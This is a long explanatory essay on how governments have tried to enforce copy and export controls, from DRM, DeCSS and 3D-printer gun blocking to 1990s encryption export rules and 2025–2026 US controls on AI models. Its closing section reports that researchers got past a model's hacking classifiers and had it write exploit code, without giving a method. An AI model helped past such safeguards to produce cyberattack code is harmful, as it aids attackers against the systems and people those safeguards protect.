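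In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002), Biddle, England and two other Microsoft engineers used "darknet" for all the ways people share copies, from file-sharing programs to discs passed between friends. They assumed that a few buyers of any widely sold work will get it in a form they can copy, that people will copy it if they can and want to, and that fast connections link them. On these assumptions, a protection system has to defeat its most skilled customer, because everyone else can download what that customer unlocks.

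If 10 million people own a player and each has a one-in-a-million chance of unlocking a film, the chance that nobody succeeds is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or about one in 22,000. Freedom to Tinker (2002), the blog of the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten, summed up the problem as "break once, infringe anywhere".

A strong copy-protection design forces an attacker to start again with each player, while a weak one lets them use what they learn from one player to break into every other player of the same kind. Even the strongest design cannot protect a film after somebody has unlocked it, because the unlocked copy no longer needs an approved player.

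The engineers' pessimism depended on how easily people could share. They thought even weak protection would work well if people shared only within small, isolated groups, because each group would have to break it separately. They expected that lawsuits could shut down the searchable indexes that connected strangers, but that friends would go on sharing through encrypted connections. They advised sellers to compete on convenience and low cost, which is roughly how music streaming later succeeded. They doubted that stronger locks would help, because a locked song is worth less to a buyer than an unlocked one.

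### From recorders to tools

Congress's first copy-protection rule for devices was narrow. Record companies worried about digital tape recorders because a copy could be as good as the original. The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 required consumer digital audio recorders to include a system that let people copy an original recording but not make copies of that copy. Manufacturers paid a royalty of 2% on recorders and 3% on blank media, and in return record companies could not sue consumers for private copying with these machines.

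The Act covered machines designed or marketed mainly for recording music, which left out computers. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover the Rio, a portable MP3 player, because the Rio took its songs from a computer's hard drive. Napster appeared the same year, and soon most digital copying took place on machines the Act did not cover.

Congress had already tried another approach in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The act, which created takedown notices, also made it illegal to bypass technology that controls access to a copyrighted work, or to distribute tools for doing so. It did not generally require manufacturers to make their products respond to copy protection, except that analogue video recorders had to respond to one existing anti-copying signal.

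Film studios soon used the ban on tools. In 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and others released DeCSS, a program that unlocked DVDs. They had learned how to do this from a licensed software player that protected its key badly. Eight studios sued Eric Corley, whose hacker magazine *2600* had posted the program. In 2000 a trial court ordered him to take it down and to stop linking to other copies. In November 2001 the appeals court upheld the order in *Universal v. Corley*. It accepted that computer code can be speech, an issue also raised in the dispute over encryption exports, but held that Congress could regulate what the code did.

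The order bound Corley and his magazine, but DeCSS spread anyway, even on T-shirts, as Biddle and colleagues noted. A Norwegian court acquitted Johansen in 2003. Biddle and colleagues still counted DVD protection as a huge commercial success. It stopped most customers from copying discs easily, and the studios' tolerated leakage was high enough that the business survived the broken lock.

The law also affected people who were not pirates. In 2001 Felten withdrew a paper on weaknesses in the music industry's proposed watermarks after the record companies' association warned him that he might be liable. He presented it a few months later, after going to court.

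### Proposals to cover every device

DRM works only on files that arrive locked, and a computer will also play an unlocked copy, whoever made it. In March 2002 Senator Ernest Hollings introduced the Consumer Broadband and Digital Television Promotion Act, which would have required security standards for any hardware or software that could reproduce or display copyrighted works in digital form. Manufacturers, copyright owners and consumer groups would have had a year to agree on the standards, after which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would have set them. Disney supported the bill, Intel opposed it, and it never came to a vote.

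Between 1992 and 2002, the proposed rules grew from covering a few kinds of recorder to covering almost everything with a processor. This fits an enforcement-need slope, since copying had moved to the devices that the first rule left out. But legislators can decline the next step, as they did with the wider rule, which would have imposed costs on the whole computer industry, a much larger industry than film and music.

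Biddle and colleagues explained why such a rule would probably have failed even if Congress had passed it. They considered devices that check films for a watermark and refuse to play marked films without a licence. Buyers would prefer devices that played everything, so only a law could make the detectors common. Even then, simple changes to a film could remove the watermark, and somebody would extract the secret key that the detectors would generally have to share.

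If the detector was in software, the owner of the device could replace the software. If it was in hardware, the engineers expected it to be useless within days of release, while customers would keep the hardware for years. A government that wanted to keep it working would have to force people to update their machines, which the engineers called intrusive and impractical. If a government ordered operating systems to refuse to open banned model weights, owners could replace the operating system too, so a reliable check would have to go into hardware, as in proposals for controls built into AI chips.

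The FCC tried a smaller mandate in November 2003. Broadcasters would add a marker, the "broadcast flag", to digital television programmes, and from July 2005 new receivers, including television cards for computers, would have to limit the copying and redistribution of programmes that carried it. Receivers sold earlier would not have responded to the flag, so many machines already in use could still have made unrestricted copies. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in May 2005, before it took effect. The court held that the FCC had authority over broadcasting but not over what a receiver did with a programme after the broadcast ended. Attempts in Congress to give the FCC that authority failed, and the FCC deleted the rule in 2011.

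### Hidden software and Doctorow's argument

In 2005 the record company Sony BMG sold CDs that installed copy-control software on Windows computers. The software hid its files from the computer's owner and was hard to remove. Mark Russinovich, a security researcher, found it on his computer and published his findings on 31 October. Within two weeks, other people were using the software to hide malicious programs, and Sony BMG was recalling the discs. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a Princeton graduate student had already found security flaws in the software but delayed publishing them for several weeks while he consulted lawyers about the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998.

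In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk at a hackers' conference, the novelist and campaigner Cory Doctorow (2011) treats this episode as the natural result of trying to limit what computers can do. He says legislators can agree to ban hands-free phones in cars, because a car without one is still a car, but would refuse a request for a wheel that bank robbers cannot use, because nobody knows how to make one. Legislators tend to think of a computer program as a removable feature, like the phone. But a general-purpose computer can run any program that somebody writes for it, and nobody knows how to build one that runs every program except the forbidden ones.

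The nearest substitute, he argues, is an ordinary computer with an extra program that watches the other programs and stops the owner from switching it off. The extra program would achieve little if the owner could see and remove it, so its makers have reason to hide it. He concludes that DRM always ends up as malware, and that attempts to control the internet end up as surveillance and censorship.

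Doctorow also describes how one rule leads to another. After sellers encrypt a file, they have to stop the customer from saving the unlocked version, finding the key, sharing what she finds and telling others how she did it. When the rules fail, their supporters can say the rules were too weak. This is close to the political form of an enforcement-need slope, but it also includes a technical reason for the failure.

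The Sony BMG case supports his claim about concealment, but the company acted without a mandate and retreated when customers found out. Record companies then largely stopped locking the music they sold. By 2009 Apple's iTunes store, the largest seller of downloads, was selling all its songs without DRM. The 1992 recorder rule also counts against the word "always". Congress left computers out of it, accepted that it no longer covered most copying, and never required a monitoring program.

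### Locks that companies chose

Game consoles have blocked unapproved games since the 1980s, which lets their makers charge publishers a fee and makes piracy harder. Doctorow complained that Nintendo's 3DS checked its built-in software for tampering and disabled itself if it found any. Similarly, the iPhone normally runs only programs that Apple has approved.

These devices fit part of his description, since another party decides what the owner may run. They fit the part about hidden spyware less well, because Apple does not conceal the restriction and many customers value it for keeping out malicious programs. The 1998 law strengthened these locks by restricting tools that remove them, but it did not require anyone to build them. Since 2010, an exemption from the US Librarian of Congress has let phone owners break the lock themselves to install lawful software. European Union law has required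 Apple to allow rival app stores there since 2024.

Locked phones matter for enforcement because their makers already control which software can be installed, so a government does not have to create that control. In October 2019 Apple removed an app that Hong Kong protesters were using to track the police, after criticism from Chinese state media. Apple could do this alone, although more than a billion people use iPhones. A government could use the same control to keep banned AI models off phones. It would have much less power over ordinary desktop computers, whose owners can generally install what they like.

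### Banknotes

Central banks persuaded manufacturers to build a narrow check for banknotes into ordinary equipment. Many colour copiers detect a pattern of small circles on banknotes and will not copy the notes. A group of central banks also developed software that detects images of notes, and supplies it free to companies that make printers and image programs. Adobe included it in Photoshop in 2003, and users discovered it a few months later when the program would not open pictures of money. Companies adopted the system voluntarily, although press reports in 2004 said that European officials were considering making it compulsory.

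The detection has stayed narrow for more than twenty years. It still looks for banknotes, and central banks have not used it to make image programs report their users or reject other kinds of picture. One reason is that central banks design the notes and can print the same mark on every one. Another is that the check does not have to catch every forger. A forger can use another program, but shopkeepers and banks also examine notes, and the paper is hard to imitate. The European Central Bank counted about 18 counterfeits for every million genuine euro notes in circulation in 2024.

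A broader measure against counterfeiting is the pattern of nearly invisible yellow dots that many colour laser printers add to every page, whatever its content. The dots can identify the printer and the time of printing. The Electronic Frontier Foundation decoded one version in 2005. Manufacturers started adding the dots before the image software existed, so they were not responding to its failure. But the dots show that a single purpose can lead to both a narrow check and broad tracking.

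### 3D printers and gun parts

A 3D printer builds an object from thin layers of material, usually plastic, following a digital design. New York made 3D-printed firearms illegal in 2019, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns* (2026). Homemade guns kept spreading. *N.Y. bill would require 3-D printers to be sold with tech* (Lieb, 2026) reports that police sent federal authorities about 1,600 privately made guns from crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, but the figures do not show how many were 3D-printed.

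On 27 May 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a budget law that extended enforcement to files and machines. It makes unlawful possession or distribution of certain gun designs a crime, and will eventually require 3D printers sold in New York to refuse to make guns and illegal gun parts. Hochul's office said the law had to keep up with technology. This is a fairly clear enforcement-need slope, because people were evading New York's ban and the state responded by controlling the equipment.

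*N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA*, as published by Public.law, requires 3D printers to block every job until an algorithm has checked and cleared the design. Its definition of a printer also covers machines that cut an object to shape. The state may build a library of gun designs, including scans of seized weapons, for companies that develop the algorithms. Lieb reports that Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, compared the idea to an app that identifies a tree from a photograph.

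Guns are harder to screen for than banknotes because their designers do not cooperate and can change a shape to avoid a match, while harmless machine parts may resemble gun parts. Lieb cites an estimate of more than 3 million 3D printers worldwide. If each did one job a week, a checker that wrongly rejected one job in a thousand would block about 156,000 harmless jobs a year. Privacy depends on where the checking happens. New York defines the algorithm as a "software service", which could run inside the printer or on a company's server that receives every customer's designs.

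California followed on 26 September, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 2047. Its requirement depends on whether ASTM International, which writes technical standards, publishes one for blocking technology. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the state's Department of Justice must check for a standard every three months, starting no later than July 2027. If a standard shows that blocking is feasible, the department has up to 24 months to write its own rules, and the sales ban begins a year after that. The department can stop checking if there is no standard by July 2029. A standard published just before that date could delay the ban until the middle of 2032.

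The bill was stricter earlier in the year. Drafts in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) made it a crime to disable the blocker with intent to make guns, and described two ways of building one. The printer could check each job in its built-in software, or accept instructions only from a single program that did the checking. The second design would have locked a previously open machine, much as Doctorow predicted, because a check is easy to avoid if the printer also takes instructions from other software. The final law contains neither the crime nor the two designs. Legislators also dropped a compulsory list of approved printers and civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, according to *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026). The law exempts existing machines (Udinmwen, *California’s new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology*, 2026).

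New York may still return to stricter designs, because its working group must recommend safeguards against circumvention and a simple software check would offer little protection. The group can also report that blocking is not feasible, in which case the state need not write any rules unless that finding changes. Lieb expects the requirement to start in 2029 at the earliest. Before the rules had taken effect, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's Mir (2026) called the law a mandate for surveillance and censorship in *Don’t Repeat NY’s 3D Printing Blunder* and warned California not to copy it. Supporters, including the gun-control group Everytown in *Leading the Way* (2026), present blocking as a response to the growing number of printed guns and parts that police recover.

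The printer rules may not achieve much on their own. San Francisco's city attorney alleges that state officers now recover about 11,000 homemade guns and conversion kits a year, up from about two dozen a decade ago. But law enforcement officials say guns assembled from mail-order kits are far more common than fully printed ones, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New California ghost gun lawsuit takes aim at company* (2026). Even a perfect blocker would miss guns built from kits and guns made on printers that people already own.

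California officials have begun suing without waiting for the blocker. In February 2026 San Francisco and the state attorney general sued Gatalog, an online library of files for making more than 150 guns and accessories. In October San Diego County sued Polymaker, which makes the plastic filament that 3D printers use. Almost all filament goes into harmless objects, so the county's case relies on the company's conduct. The county alleges that Polymaker deliberately marketed filament to Californians for making illegal weapons, an argument similar to the one that defeated Grokster.

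## The fight over encryption exports, 1991 to 2000

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption to keep it from foreigners, while leaving Americans free to use it. Encryption software, like model weights, is a file that anyone can copy, and it got abroad despite the rule almost from the start. Officials and legislators proposed several wider controls, the broadest of which would have given the police access to encryption sold inside the country. None of them succeeded, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the original rule as well.

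### Why encryption counted as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For decades after the Second World War, nearly all the buyers of serious encryption equipment were governments and armies, so American law put it on the same list as weapons. An exporter needed a State Department licence that named the final customer, and a company selling software through shops could not name its customers. The department relied on advice from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2000) point out that the law on military exports let officials refuse a sale even if the buyer could get something just as good elsewhere. Both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker that stood to gain from freer exports.

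The NSA could tolerate considerable leakage under the export rule. Some foreign governments and criminals could obtain strong encryption without defeating the rule's purpose, as long as most of the world's traffic stayed unprotected. An interception system has a fraction of a second to decide whether to record a message, and when few people encrypt their messages, an encrypted one stands out as worth recording.

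Payments and business records were beginning to move between computers, which required encryption to be safe. In 1991 COCOM, through which the United States and its allies coordinated export controls, decided to allow exports of mass-market encryption software. The United States kept its own separate rules, according to Koops's *Crypto Law Survey*.

### The 40-bit limit

In 1992 the NSA and the Commerce Department made a deal with RSA Data Security, a maker of encryption software. Products that used either of two RSA algorithms would get quick approval for export if their keys were no longer than 40 bits.

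A 40-bit key can take 2⁴⁰ values, or about 1.1 trillion. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 56-bit keys of the government's own Data Encryption Standard (DES) would have taken the same computer 65,536 times as long, or nearly 5,500 years. But attackers could use more than one personal computer. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit test message in three and a half hours with about 250 university workstations. The following year, a machine that the Electronic Frontier Foundation had built for less than $250,000 found a DES key in 56 hours.

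Forty-bit keys didn't suit businesses, because a month of secrecy is too short for product plans. They didn't suit the NSA either, because if even a few per cent of the world's messages had used them, the agency could not have decrypted those messages fast enough to decide which to keep.

The limit applied only to exports, but it also weakened the products Americans bought. The typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Making a second, stronger version for the home market cost money, the two versions had to work together, and foreign customers would know theirs was the weaker one. Many companies therefore sold one weak version everywhere. Netscape did make two versions of its web browser, with 128-bit keys for Americans and 40-bit keys for everyone else, but many Americans used the weaker one because it was easier to download.

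Diffie and Landau believe that officials came to value export controls at least as much for this effect at home as for their effect abroad. Banisar similarly argues in *Stopping Science* that the agencies used export law to influence domestic policy. If they are right, the government gained influence over domestic software without asking Congress for it, by regulating a few companies that mostly obeyed. An enforcement-need slope, by contrast, starts with people who disobey.

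### PGP and the printed book

In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that encrypted email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Someone posted it on the internet, and it quickly spread abroad. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated Zimmermann, but prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charging him or explaining their decision.

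While the investigation was under way, MIT Press published PGP's source code, the text of the program as programmers write it, as a book in a typeface that a scanner could read easily. The government did not challenge the book, and Diffie and Landau suspect that this helps explain why it dropped the case. In 1997 Zimmermann's company and volunteers in Europe legally moved a later version there on paper. The company sent more than 6,000 printed pages, and the volunteers scanned and corrected them until they had a working program.

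By then the Commerce Department had taken over the regulation of most encryption exports. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), a rule issued on 30 December, treated putting encryption code on a website as an export if people abroad could reach it. To avoid this, the publisher had to check that every computer requesting the file was in the United States and make every recipient acknowledge the export rules. Printed books stayed exempt, but the exemption did not cover the same text on a disk. The bureau reserved the option of controlling printed code that a scanner could read, but never used it.

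This is the part of the history closest to an enforcement-need slope. The code had gotten out first over the internet and then on paper, and regulators covered the first route and left open covering the second. But the bureau did not cite PGP to justify the rule. It said that the change "involves no new curtailment of exports" and that encryption software deserved special treatment because of what it does when it runs.

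Officials also protected the rule from evidence that it was failing. American export law normally requires the government to consider whether foreigners can buy a comparable product elsewhere. In November 1996 President Clinton exempted encryption from that requirement, on the grounds that examining the question in public or in court would reveal secrets.

### Clipper and key recovery

The first proposal for wider control had come three years earlier, in April 1993, when the White House announced the Clipper chip for encrypting telephone calls. The chip would use an 80-bit key, about 17 million times harder to guess than a DES key. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two federal agencies, and officials with legal authority to listen could obtain both halves. Using the chip was voluntary. The White House said it was not proposing to ban other encryption, but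 it also denied that Americans had a right to unbreakable commercial products.

Officials promoted the Clipper chip because they were worried about lawful encryption at home, where AT&T was preparing to sell an encrypting device for ordinary telephones. They did not present it as a remedy for leaking exports. Few people bought Clipper phones. In 1994 the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a flaw that let users keep the encryption while defeating the government's access. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) treats his discovery as fatal to the chip.

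The December 1996 rule kept the wider demand in another form, allowing companies to export 56-bit products for two years if they committed to key recovery. This meant building products that let officials with legal authority read encrypted messages "without the cooperation or knowledge of the user". A company had to submit a business plan, meet its milestones and renew its permission every six months. An organisation acceptable to the bureau would hold the keys.

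The Clinton administration described this as a relaxation, which it was for companies that had been limited to 40 bits. But the administration loosened one rule in exchange for a different power. It justified this by citing commercial pressure and the needs of the police, not evasion. In September 1998 the government dropped the condition for 56-bit products, but by then customers around the world expected 128 bits.

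Diffie and Landau describe how officials, who could hardly defend spying on friendly countries in public, instead justified access to encrypted messages by talking about terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles. Their proposals then drifted towards what the police needed, which was to read particular suspects' messages with a court order, and the intelligence agencies lost some of their enthusiasm. The police could tolerate much less leakage than the NSA, because the suspects they most wanted to hear were the likeliest to look for encryption without a government key, and a voluntary system would have missed them.

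### The 1997 attempt to require access at home

In 1997 Louis Freeh, the director of the FBI, asked Congress for controls on encryption inside the United States. The House of Representatives was considering the Security and Freedom through Encryption (SAFE) bill, which was meant to relax export controls. In September the House Intelligence Committee rewrote it to require that encryption products made or sold in the country from early 2000 give the police immediate access to readable text under a court order. Two weeks later the House Commerce Committee rejected a similar amendment by 35 votes to 16. Neither version reached the full House, and the Clinton administration did not adopt domestic controls as its policy.

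Banisar's description of the FBI as leading the calls for new domestic laws fits the events of 1997 better than Diffie and Landau's claim that nobody made a serious effort to get Congress to limit domestic use of encryption. Their claim understates what the Intelligence Committee did.

Freeh argued that criminals and terrorists in the United States would escape wiretaps. The export rule had never restricted their purchases at home, so he was not complaining that people had broken it. But the rule had probably helped domestic wiretapping indirectly, by keeping strong encryption out of most mass-market software. A law that freed exports would have spread it widely, and a domestic access rule would have made up for the FBI's loss. In that sense the amendment was a condition on repeal, and it could have left Americans with less freedom than the export rule the bill set out to relax.

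### Why the government gave way

In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises Congress on science, published a study by sixteen experts, thirteen of whom had security clearances. Many had worked in government, and opponents of the controls expected them to support the administration. But the experts concluded that the benefits of wider encryption outweighed the drawbacks and that companies should be able to export DES products easily.

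A year later, eleven cryptographers and computer scientists, including Blaze and Diffie, found key recovery systems less secure and more costly than ordinary encryption (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 1997, *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*). Somebody would have to store keys for millions of users and release them to the police within hours, and thieves and foreign spies would have a reason to attack the store. The police would have wanted only a small number of these keys, but they could not know in advance which ones, so a system meant for reading a few suspects' messages had to cover everyone. A search for leaked weights on private computers would face the same difficulty.

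The argument about money probably mattered more to Congress. Kehl and colleagues report that by the mid-1990s experts were projecting billions of dollars in losses for American companies. These were forecasts, but foreign makers were already selling strong products that American companies could not export. By 1999 a version of the SAFE bill had passed all five committees that had to consider it, and the domestic access rule had not become law. On 16 September Vice President Al Gore, who was running for president and wanted support in Silicon Valley, announced that the administration would make similar changes itself.

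One response to a failing rule is to repeal it, and here officials chose a cautious form of repeal. They changed the regulations before Congress could change the law, so they kept the legal power to bring the controls back.

### Code as speech

The administration was also in danger of losing in court. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein had written a short encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. The department replied that he needed one for the source code, for English instructions describing the same steps, and for his academic paper. It withdrew the claim about the paper after he sued.

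In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), two of three federal appeals judges found the export rules unconstitutional. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations, so requiring a licence restrained speech before publication. American courts accept such restraints only with strict safeguards, and these rules had few. Officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security, cases referred to the president had no firm time limit, and applicants could not appeal to a judge. The government argued that source code differs from other writing because it can control a computer, but the judges answered that speech does not lose its protection when it also has a function. They took no position on object code, the binary instructions a computer runs directly.

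The court agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew the opinion, then sent the case back to the trial court in April 2000 after the government had changed its rules, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, brought a similar case because he wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Officials told him that he could export a printed textbook chapter containing the code without a licence, but that an electronic copy might need one. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said that national security can outweigh that protection and that courts should consider what the code does when judging a restriction. It then returned the case to the trial court to consider the new rules. The two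 cases gave the government reason to avoid the Supreme Court, but left no final ruling on whether it could require a licence to publish code.

### The rules of January 2000

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), which took effect on 14 January, let companies export encryption of any key length to individuals and businesses almost anywhere after a technical review. Companies could ship if the bureau did not object within 30 days. They could also sell mass-market products to foreign governments, but still needed a licence to sell them other products. Embargoes on seven countries remained.

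Source code that anyone could use without paying a royalty faced the lightest rules. Publishers only had to email the bureau the web address, or send a copy, by the time the code went online. They no longer had to check where downloaders were, and the bureau stated that posting a file anyone could download did not count as knowingly exporting it to a banned country. In a separate announcement, the Bureau of Export Administration (2000) said that its relaxation for source code went further than the September promise.

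Diffie and Landau attribute the change partly to programs written by loose groups of volunteers in several countries. The old rules assumed that an identifiable company made and controlled a finished product. Their legal basis was doubtful when they were applied to volunteers, and compliance was low. The government responded by reducing its requirements. It eased the controls again later that year, after the European Union had freed most of its own trade in encryption, but some requirements persisted. In 2002 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2002), the same agency under a new name, still imposed a 30-day review on mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits.

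### FREAK and Logjam

Weak encryption remained in software after the rule that had produced it ended. Web browsers and servers of the 1990s had to support "export-grade" settings so that American and foreign software could communicate. After 2000 American companies had no legal reason to keep these settings, but programmers often left them in place because removing old code can break things and nobody expected anyone to use the settings.

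In March 2015 researchers at the French institute Inria, Microsoft and elsewhere announced a flaw they named FREAK. An attacker between a browser and a website could make the two fall back on an export-grade key of 512 bits, which could by then be broken in hours with about $100 of rented computing. When researchers first scanned for the problem, more than a third of websites with trusted security certificates were vulnerable, including the NSA's public site. In May a larger team announced Logjam, a related weakness in another method of agreeing on keys, which affected about 8% of the million most popular websites that used secure connections.

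Software makers corrected both flaws fairly quickly. There is no public record of large thefts through either, though such attacks would leave few traces. People who were children when the limits ended, in countries the rule had never targeted, had for years used connections that were weaker than they appeared.

### Whether the slope was real

According to Kehl and colleagues, companies, privacy groups and technical experts together defeated the government's push for access to encrypted communications in the 1990s. They wrote for a think tank that favours strong encryption, but the order of events supports much of their account. Officials first asked for keys to encrypted telephones, then for keys to exported software, and in 1997 a congressional committee approved a requirement for access to all encryption products sold in the United States.

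The connection between the broad proposals and evasion is weaker. The big companies obeyed the export rule, and their obedience kept encryption weak at home. Clipper and the 1997 amendment were responses to lawful encryption, and key recovery was a response to companies that wanted to sell more. Only the 1996 provisions on websites and scannable print dealt directly with leaks. The broad proposals were therefore part of a struggle over police access to private messages that would probably have happened without an export rule. Opponents also had unusual resources because the controls cost a large and growing industry money.

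The outcome survived a challenge a few weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Senator Judd Gregg called for controls on encryption. Neither the Bush administration nor any other member of Congress joined him, and he dropped the idea.

Another reading is that the controls delayed strong encryption abroad for several years and did only modest damage. Diffie and Landau, who opposed the policy, accept that it succeeded for forty of its fifty years. Bernstein notes on his cr.yp.to blog (2024) that internet commerce was already booming by 1999, before the controls ended. He was rebutting a claim that strong encryption had made corporate surveillance possible, but the same fact suggests that weak export versions did not prevent online trade from growing. The commercial damage does seem modest, but that is harder to say of the damage to security, given what researchers found in 2015.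 Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can weigh either kind of damage against the benefit, because what the NSA learned during the delay is secret.

### Where model weights differ

In 1991, anyone with a copy of PGP could run it on an ordinary home computer without anyone else's help. The largest open-weight models are too big for a home computer even after compression, so a government that lost control of one could still give orders to the companies that run it for customers. Governments had no such option with PGP, and they don't have it with small models that fit on a home graphics card, so the encryption comparison is much closer for those models.

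Encryption was also easy to recreate. The government had published DES in full, Snuffle took up less than four printed pages, and a competent programmer abroad could write a new program from a description. Nobody can rebuild a model's weights from a description without repeating the training run. Stopping the first release of a set of weights would therefore achieve more than stopping one encryption program, at least until a foreign laboratory published something as good. Nobody could get around the rule by printing the weights in a book either, because the 235 gigabytes of Qwen3-235B would fill about 94 million pages at two characters for each byte and 5,000 characters to a page.

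The court rulings may not help people who publish weights either. The Ninth Circuit relied on the fact that programmers write source code for other people to read. Almost nobody can learn anything by reading a model's weights, which makes them more like object code, which the judges did not rule on.

A weights ban aimed at catastrophic misuse would also need to be far stricter than the NSA's controls. The agency could lose access to a few foreign users' messages and still read most of the world's traffic. Encryption protects the people who use it, so a leak mainly hurt the agency's ability to eavesdrop. A leaked model that could help someone make a biological weapon might lead to the deaths of people who had never used it. A government worried about that could not accept the compromise of January 2000, which let publishers release encryption code if they notified the government by email.

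## Export controls on AI models since 2025

The United States has twice used export law to control AI models. In January 2025 it adopted a rule on model weights, then withdrew it before companies had to comply. In June 2026 it ordered one company to block foreigners from using two hosted models. Neither measure covered published weights. China's draft controls, proposed in October 2026, cover weights but not hosted services, so the two countries' approaches would need very different kinds of enforcement.

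### The weights rule of January 2025

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued a rule on the spread of advanced chips and AI models. The law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* describes the rule's model provisions as the first export controls on AI model weights. They covered closed models, those whose developers had not published the weights, trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* notes that the bureau extended the control to some weights produced abroad.

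The rule did not apply to weights that anyone could download, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*. A developer might therefore have needed a licence to send a powerful model privately to one foreign company, but not to publish it for the whole world. This exemption made the rule easier to enforce, because officials only had to watch a few developers and their private transfers, but it would make little sense if the aim were to stop dangerous models from spreading by every route.

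The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* would have made cloud companies do some of the checking. It added a warning sign to the know-your-customer guidance for exporters, which concerned cloud companies that helped train a covered model for a customer whose parent company was based in certain foreign countries. Such a customer rents thousands of chips under a contract, so a cloud company can find out who owns that customer without checking its others.

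Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that the new requirements "would have stifled American innovation" (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The rule therefore provides no evidence of how well such a control would have worked.

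### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look like help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that used it for defence.

Three days later, at 5:21 pm, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He required the company to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.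 The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a note by the law firm Spencer Fane. Anthropic switched off both models for every customer and kept its older models running.

Lutnick cited a power to stop exports that might reach a foreign military's intelligence services, as Gizmodo's *Feds’ Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic’s Most Powerful Models* explains. He did not mention hacking. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave a fuller account. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports his claim that a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and that the bypass could make a cyber weapon work. Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that it had refused.

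Anthropic disputes the seriousness of what Amazon's researchers found. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. According to Gizmodo, many of them used other models, including open ones, for similar work every day. If they were right, the order kept very little from foreign hackers.

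Officials may have had another motive. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a report that the officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities through distillation. The report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said nobody had raised the matter with it.

### Why everybody lost access

Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. A website can guess a visitor's country from their internet address, but a VPN can disguise it, and the order also covered foreigners inside the United States. Export law counts people as foreign unless they are citizens or lawful permanent residents, with a few exceptions. To keep the models running for Americans, Anthropic would have needed to know each user's immigration status by that evening.

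The order also allowed no mistakes, since serving any foreign user without a licence could be a violation. In the enforcement formula, tolerated leakage was zero, so Anthropic had to catch every attempt. A company that cannot tell unlicensed foreign users from everyone else can only do this by refusing everyone.

With more time, Anthropic could have asked users for a passport or proof of residence. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". If 100 million of them were entitled to use it, an automated document check that wrongly rejected 1% would cut off a million people. People could also lend a verified account to someone else.

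Checking Anthropic's own accounts would not have been enough. Many people use its models through other companies' software, so the order to Anthropic would have led to nationality checks at thousands of other companies. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to look for every internal tool, coding program and automated agent that might use the two models. If a bank's customer service software used Fable 5, for example, the bank would have needed to know which of its staff were foreign and keep their requests away from the model.

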